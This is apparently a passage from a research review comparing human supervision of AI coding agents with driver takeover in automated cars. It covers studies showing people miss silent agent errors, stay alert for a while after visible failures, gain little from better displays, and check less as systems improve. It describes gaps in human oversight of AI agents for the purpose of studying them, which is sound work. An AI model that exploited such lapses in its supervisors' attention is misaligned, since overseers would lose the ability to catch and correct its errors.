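Simulated users could provide many more corrections, as simulated supervisors do for robots. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns real coding sessions into tests with a simulated user and finds that better agents need fewer corrections. Human annotators couldn't reliably tell the simulated sessions from real ones. But the simulated user can't interrupt the agent during a turn, so these tests can't show how the timing of interruptions affects the result.

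### Which takeover findings have been tested here

The best-supported parallel with driving is that people miss silent errors even when they appear to be overseeing the machine. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants ran checks and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants studied records, but both groups missed many errors. Similarly, drivers in Victor and colleagues' study hit an obstacle they were looking at. The causes may differ, since many of those drivers expected the car to act, while many of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers ran checks that couldn't have exposed the defect.

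Direct but weaker evidence also suggests that people are more careful for a while after a visible failure. Drivers watched the road more after the car made an error, and programmers caught more silent defects right after a visible one. Better displays have had mixed results in both settings. They made drivers feel more aware and reviewers more confident, but did not clearly help either group catch more problems.

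Other comparisons are still only analogies. None of these studies measured whether people correct an agent's work less well than they would correct the same work if it were their own, so the effect of being led into a situation remains untested. The studies also didn't train agents on human corrections that varied in lateness or quality, as researchers have done with simulated robots. None is directly comparable to the virtual dog experiment, in which ratings depended on the learner's past behaviour.

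Interviews give some support to the idea that supervisors get worse as the machine improves. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and some said they checked less once the system had done well. But none of these experiments varied an agent's reliability over weeks or months of use. The figures for takeover time and for steering after a takeover don't transfer to work that people can pause, though they may be relevant when an agent is about to do something irreversible.
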